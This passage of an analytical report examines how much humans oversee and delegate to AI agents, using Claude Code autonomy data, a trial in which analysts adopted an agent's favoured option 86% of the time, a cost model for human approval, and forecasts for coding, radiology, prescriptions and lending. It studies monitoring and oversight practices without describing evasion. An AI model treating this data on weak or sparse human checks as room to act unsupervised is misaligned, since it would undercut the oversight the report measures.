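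None of this shows that the supervisors are in control. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. They can supervise well without reading it all, but only if they have a good way to choose what to read. Market pressure works best on errors that the business itself pays for, so it gives a lender little reason to worry about creditworthy people it has turned away.

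### Where the comparison with chess breaks down

Correspondence chess players still choose every move two decades after engines overtook the best humans, which suggests that people can keep formal authority, or the final say, long after machines surpass them. But top-level correspondence games now almost always end in draws, so the players' choices may no longer matter, leaving them without real authority. How far either conclusion applies elsewhere depends on several unusual features of chess.

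The rules of chess define winning completely, and the board shows everything relevant to the next move, so an engine doesn't need a person to explain the goal or supply missing facts. An insurer, by contrast, wants to pay claims correctly, quickly and without losing customers, and these aims can conflict. An adjuster who visits a flooded kitchen may also be able to add facts missing from the photographs, such as a water stain.

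Chess recommendations are also easy to check. A player can test one by following the line on a board or asking another engine, and the game ends with a clear result. A bank, by contrast, can't find out whether someone it refused would have repaid the loan. Programming is closer to chess, since a developer can often run a program to see whether it works.

Correspondence players have days for each decision, so asking a person is almost no burden. A company that makes thousands of decisions a day has to pay people to review them, and as the number grows, it has to hire more reviewers or give each decision less time.

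The most important difference is that people play chess because they want to. If the correspondence federation let engines submit moves by themselves, it would be running an engine tournament, and those already exist. Its members have no reason to remove themselves from the game, even if they add nothing to the moves. An insurer does have a reason to remove an adjuster who adds nothing, because it could save her salary.

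People in other fields will therefore probably lose the formal right to decide sooner than the example of chess suggests, but their decisions will probably affect the outcome for longer.

### How much people delegate to agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own software. New Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns rather than 5%, where a turn is the work Claude does between a user's message and the point where it stops.

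Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users approve fewer actions in advance and step in when something goes wrong, which is a move from an approval design to a monitoring design. This fits both trends, but it also implies that more interruptions don't necessarily mean more oversight, because new users can reject an action before it happens and so have less need to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic doesn't report how many.

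The experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it well before then. Part of the increase could reflect who stayed rather than individual users coming to trust Claude more.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic notes that this increase didn't jump when new models came out, and infers that existing models could already work more independently than people let them. Between August and December, its own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. These results show that people can get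 more done with less intervention, but they don't measure how often an agent did something harmful while nobody was watching.

The API data cover a wider range of uses. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or sending an email, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would take one or two irreversible ones, few enough for a person to examine carefully. Human involvement was less common for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%), partly because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

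These percentages are rough because Claude itself classified the tool calls, and Anthropic can't see whether its customers review the results later. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where earlier versions of a file are usually easy to restore. As agents spread to finance or medicine, a larger share of their actions will probably be hard to undo.

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, tracks delegation more broadly. It distinguishes collaborative use, in which a person and the AI work on a task together, from delegated use, in which the person hands over the task and gives little further input.

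| Report | Type of use | Collaborative | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Claude conversations | 57% | 43% |
| January 2026 | Claude.ai | 52% | 45% |
| January 2026 | API | Not compared here | 75% |

The first row comes from Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) and the others from Anthropic (2026). The share of conversations in which users delegated a complete task had risen from 27% to 39% by the September 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Economic Index*, but by the January 2026 report collaborative use was again slightly more common on Claude.ai.

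The Index measures who does the work better than it measures who has authority over the result, because delegating a task is different from letting an AI act. A person who asks Claude to translate a letter and then decides whether to send it has delegated the translation, but the use is still advisory. Someone's close work with a coding agent may count as collaborative even though the agent is changing her files.

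The newest edition, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), gives no overall split in its main text. It rates, from 1 to 5, how much Claude decides by itself, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the chat and office products. About two-thirds of the gap comes from people delegating more of the same tasks. For a blog post, for example, the median chat took 13 rounds of messages and the median Claude Code session took a single request. A gap remained when both products used the same model. Claude Code's design may encourage people to delegate, but people who already want to delegate may also choose it.

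Few other companies publish comparable figures. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) classified 49% of messages as asking for information or advice and 40% as asking ChatGPT to produce something. These figures don't measure autonomous action, because ChatGPT can produce a text without acting on it. The closest comparison with Claude Code is Cursor, whose automated checker rarely interrupts users, partly because Cursor approves many commands in advance or runs them in a restricted environment.

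### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked at who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and 20% of the decisions about how to do the work, such as which files to change.

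This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that people will specify the work and leave much of it to AI. But session records can't show how independently a person made a decision. Claude stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops). If the user picks the approach Claude prefers, the classifier may count the decision as the user's when it was effectively Claude's.

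A randomised trial suggests that this could happen often. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favour, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If each choice had two options and the agent favoured each equally often, analysts who ignored its preference would have matched it half the time. An 86% match would then mean that changing the agent's preference changed the analysts' choice in 72% of cases (86% minus 14%).

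These questions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent wasn't necessarily a mistake. An analyst who doesn't mind which option she uses saves time by accepting the suggestion. But if thousands of analysts accept the same model's suggestions, that model will influence far more analyses than any one expert could, even though each analyst keeps the final say.

The coding study also found that people who knew more about the subject of their task got better results. Sessions with users rated novice ended in a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for those rated intermediate or higher. In centaur chess, by contrast, being good at chess barely helped. A likely explanation is that a chess engine's goal is built in, whereas a coding agent depends on its user to explain what a good result is. The coding result is uncertain because a model inferred both expertise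 and success from the same transcripts, so users who expressed themselves clearly may have scored higher on both.

### When a person's approval is worth its cost

These data come mainly from coding, so they say little directly about medicine or lending. To compare different uses, it helps to ask when an organisation gains from having a person approve each action. As in the override condition, *a* is the machine's accuracy, and *w* and *u* are the chances that the person stops a wrong action and a right one. Approval is worthwhile if

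(1 − *a*)·*w*·*H* + *V* > *r* + *t* + *a·u·S*.

Here *H* is what a wrong action costs the organisation, *S* is what it loses when the human stops a correct one, *r* is the cost of checking, and *t* is the cost of delay. *V* is what people would give up to have a human decide, apart from any gain in accuracy.

Suppose 99.9% of an agent's commands are safe and a developer stops 14% of the dangerous ones, about the rate in the Claude Code test. If reading each prompt takes 50 cents of her time, requiring her approval is worthwhile only if a dangerous command would cost more than about $3,600, even if delays and wrongly stopped commands cost nothing. It isn't worthwhile for a file she can restore in five minutes. For a live database whose loss would cost $100,000, each check is worth $14, even though she misses most of the dangerous commands.

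The table compares four uses on six factors that determine the terms of this inequality. *H* is small if an action is easy to reverse. It is also small for an organisation that isn't liable for the harm, even when the harm is large. The entries are judgments, and better programs could change several of them.

| | Coding | Radiology | Prescription renewal | Loans and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
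| **Is the machine better alone?** | Often at carrying out a plan, less often at knowing what the user wants | For some findings | Probably for simple renewals, unclear for unusual patients | Often at predicting risk, less clearly at judging need |
| **Time pressure** | High, because agents act quickly | High in emergencies | Usually low, unless the patient is running out | Usually low |
| **Cost of checking** | Low where good tests exist | High, because it means reading the scan | Moderate | High, because outcomes take years or stay unknown |
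| **Reversibility** | Usually easy, with rare serious exceptions | Poor if a disease goes untreated | Partial, since stopping a drug doesn't undo the harm | Partial, through appeals or repayment |
| **Who bears the cost of errors** | Mostly the user or employer | Patient, radiologist and hospital | Patient and prescriber, or the company | Lender or agency for wrong payments, applicant for wrong refusals |
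| **Is a human decision valued?** | Rarely | For serious diagnoses | Rarely for routine renewals | Mainly for refusals |

### Coding

Coding has gone furthest towards autonomous action, and most of the factors favour it. Tests are easy to run, most mistakes are reversible, and few people care whether a human approved a change to a file. If automated checks continue to catch more dangerous commands than human reviewers do, most developers will probably stop approving ordinary actions by the end of 2028. They should still approve plans and the few actions that could do lasting damage.

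It would count against this forecast if large employers tried automated checks and then went back to manual approval of ordinary commands. Auto-approval rates are no longer a good test, because Anthropic has changed the default and a higher rate may only mean that users left the setting alone. The part about plans would be wrong if users' share of planning decisions fell from 70% to well under half while their projects kept succeeding. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how well people can oversee and intervene in agents' actions, which would help show whether supervision is keeping up.

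### Radiology

Properly checking an AI's report takes a radiologist nearly as long as reading the scan herself, because she has to look at the whole scan. A hospital therefore saves little of her time by having her approve every report. It saves more if the AI handles some scans by itself, and Agarwal and colleagues' results also supported giving most cases to either the AI or the radiologist alone.

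The first scans that programs read alone will probably be those with a very low risk of serious disease. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for a program that independently reports on chest X-rays without abnormalities. The pulmonary embolism program described earlier would be a poor candidate for working alone because it wrongly cleared 12 patients with a clot in the sample of 1,000 scans. An untreated embolism raises the chance of death by at least 20 percentage points, so relying on those all-clears could cause two or more extra deaths if nobody else noticed the clots.

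If a program misses fewer cases of serious disease than radiologists do in tests on new patients, and the hospital or developer accepts liability, hospitals will let it clear a growing share of normal scans. Radiologists will continue to decide on abnormal scans, especially when the result depends on the patient's history or leads to surgery. If, by 2030, hospitals that met these conditions and could legally delegate still had radiologists read nearly every normal scan, that would count against this forecast and suggest that professional habits or patients' wishes matter more than the table indicates.

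### Prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which AI from the company Doctronic renews some prescriptions for chronic conditions without a doctor approving each one. A patient who has taken the same blood-pressure drug for years usually doesn't need a new diagnosis to get another supply. The programme excludes pain medication, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handles that class alone, and the AI is supposed to refer uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI's decisions, which gives the insurer a financial interest in its errors.

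Suppose a doctor's review takes $6 worth of time and stops 60% of wrong renewals, and a wrong renewal does $10,000 of harm on average. Leaving aside other costs, review is worthwhile if the AI makes more than one wrong renewal in 1,000.

A review of 250 cases is too small to establish that the AI makes a serious error in fewer than one in 1,000 renewals, the acceptable rate in this example. If the true rate were twice that, the review would still have a 61% chance of finding no serious errors. Reviewers would need to see about 3,000 renewals without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000, assuming they noticed every error. Combining several classes of drugs would provide more cases but could hide a problem with one of them.

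Routine renewals are nevertheless a good candidate for full delegation, because they are repetitive and a doctor who signs them in bulk adds little. If continued sampling shows that serious errors are rarer than under ordinary practice, and the company remains liable, other states will probably allow it within a few years. This forecast would be wrong if several states had such results and still required a clinician to approve each routine renewal. New prescriptions and drugs with a high risk of abuse should stay with clinicians for longer.

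### Loans and benefits

Lenders and their applicants bear different costs when a decision is wrong. Suppose a lender earns $300 on a good loan, and one in ten human reviews of refused applications finds a creditworthy applicant. A review then brings in $30 on average, so the lender won't pay for it if it costs $40. If a mistaken refusal also costs the applicant $2,000, perhaps because she can't replace the car she drives to work, the review is worth an average of $230 to the two of them together. Competition between lenders won't necessarily lead them to pay for these reviews, especially if they all use similar scores.

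Lenders have good reason to automate most approvals and refusals, and to involve a person mainly when the loan is large or the law gives the applicant a right to human involvement. If the law continues to allow this, routine lending will become almost fully automated, and people will handle complaints and unusual cases. Where the law requires a person in each decision, lenders will keep one, but her real authority will depend on whether regulators check what she does.

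Britain's rules on automated decisions are now looser than the EU's, so comparing the two can test this forecast. If, in 2029, people decide on ordinary loans as often in Britain as in EU countries with similar banking markets, the law matters less than the forecast assumes.

Benefits agencies will probably automate refusals more slowly than lenders. An applicant can try another lender but usually not another welfare office, and a wrongful refusal can leave her without money for food. People also have a stronger claim to an explanation from their government than from a company. Agencies are therefore likely to automate straightforward payments first and leave refusals to caseworkers, as the American rules on medical coverage leave them to clinicians. Agencies facing budget cuts could instead automate refusals first, since this saves both staff time and benefit payments. If they did so while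 caseworkers still approved payments, cost would be a better predictor of what they automate than the harm a mistake can cause.
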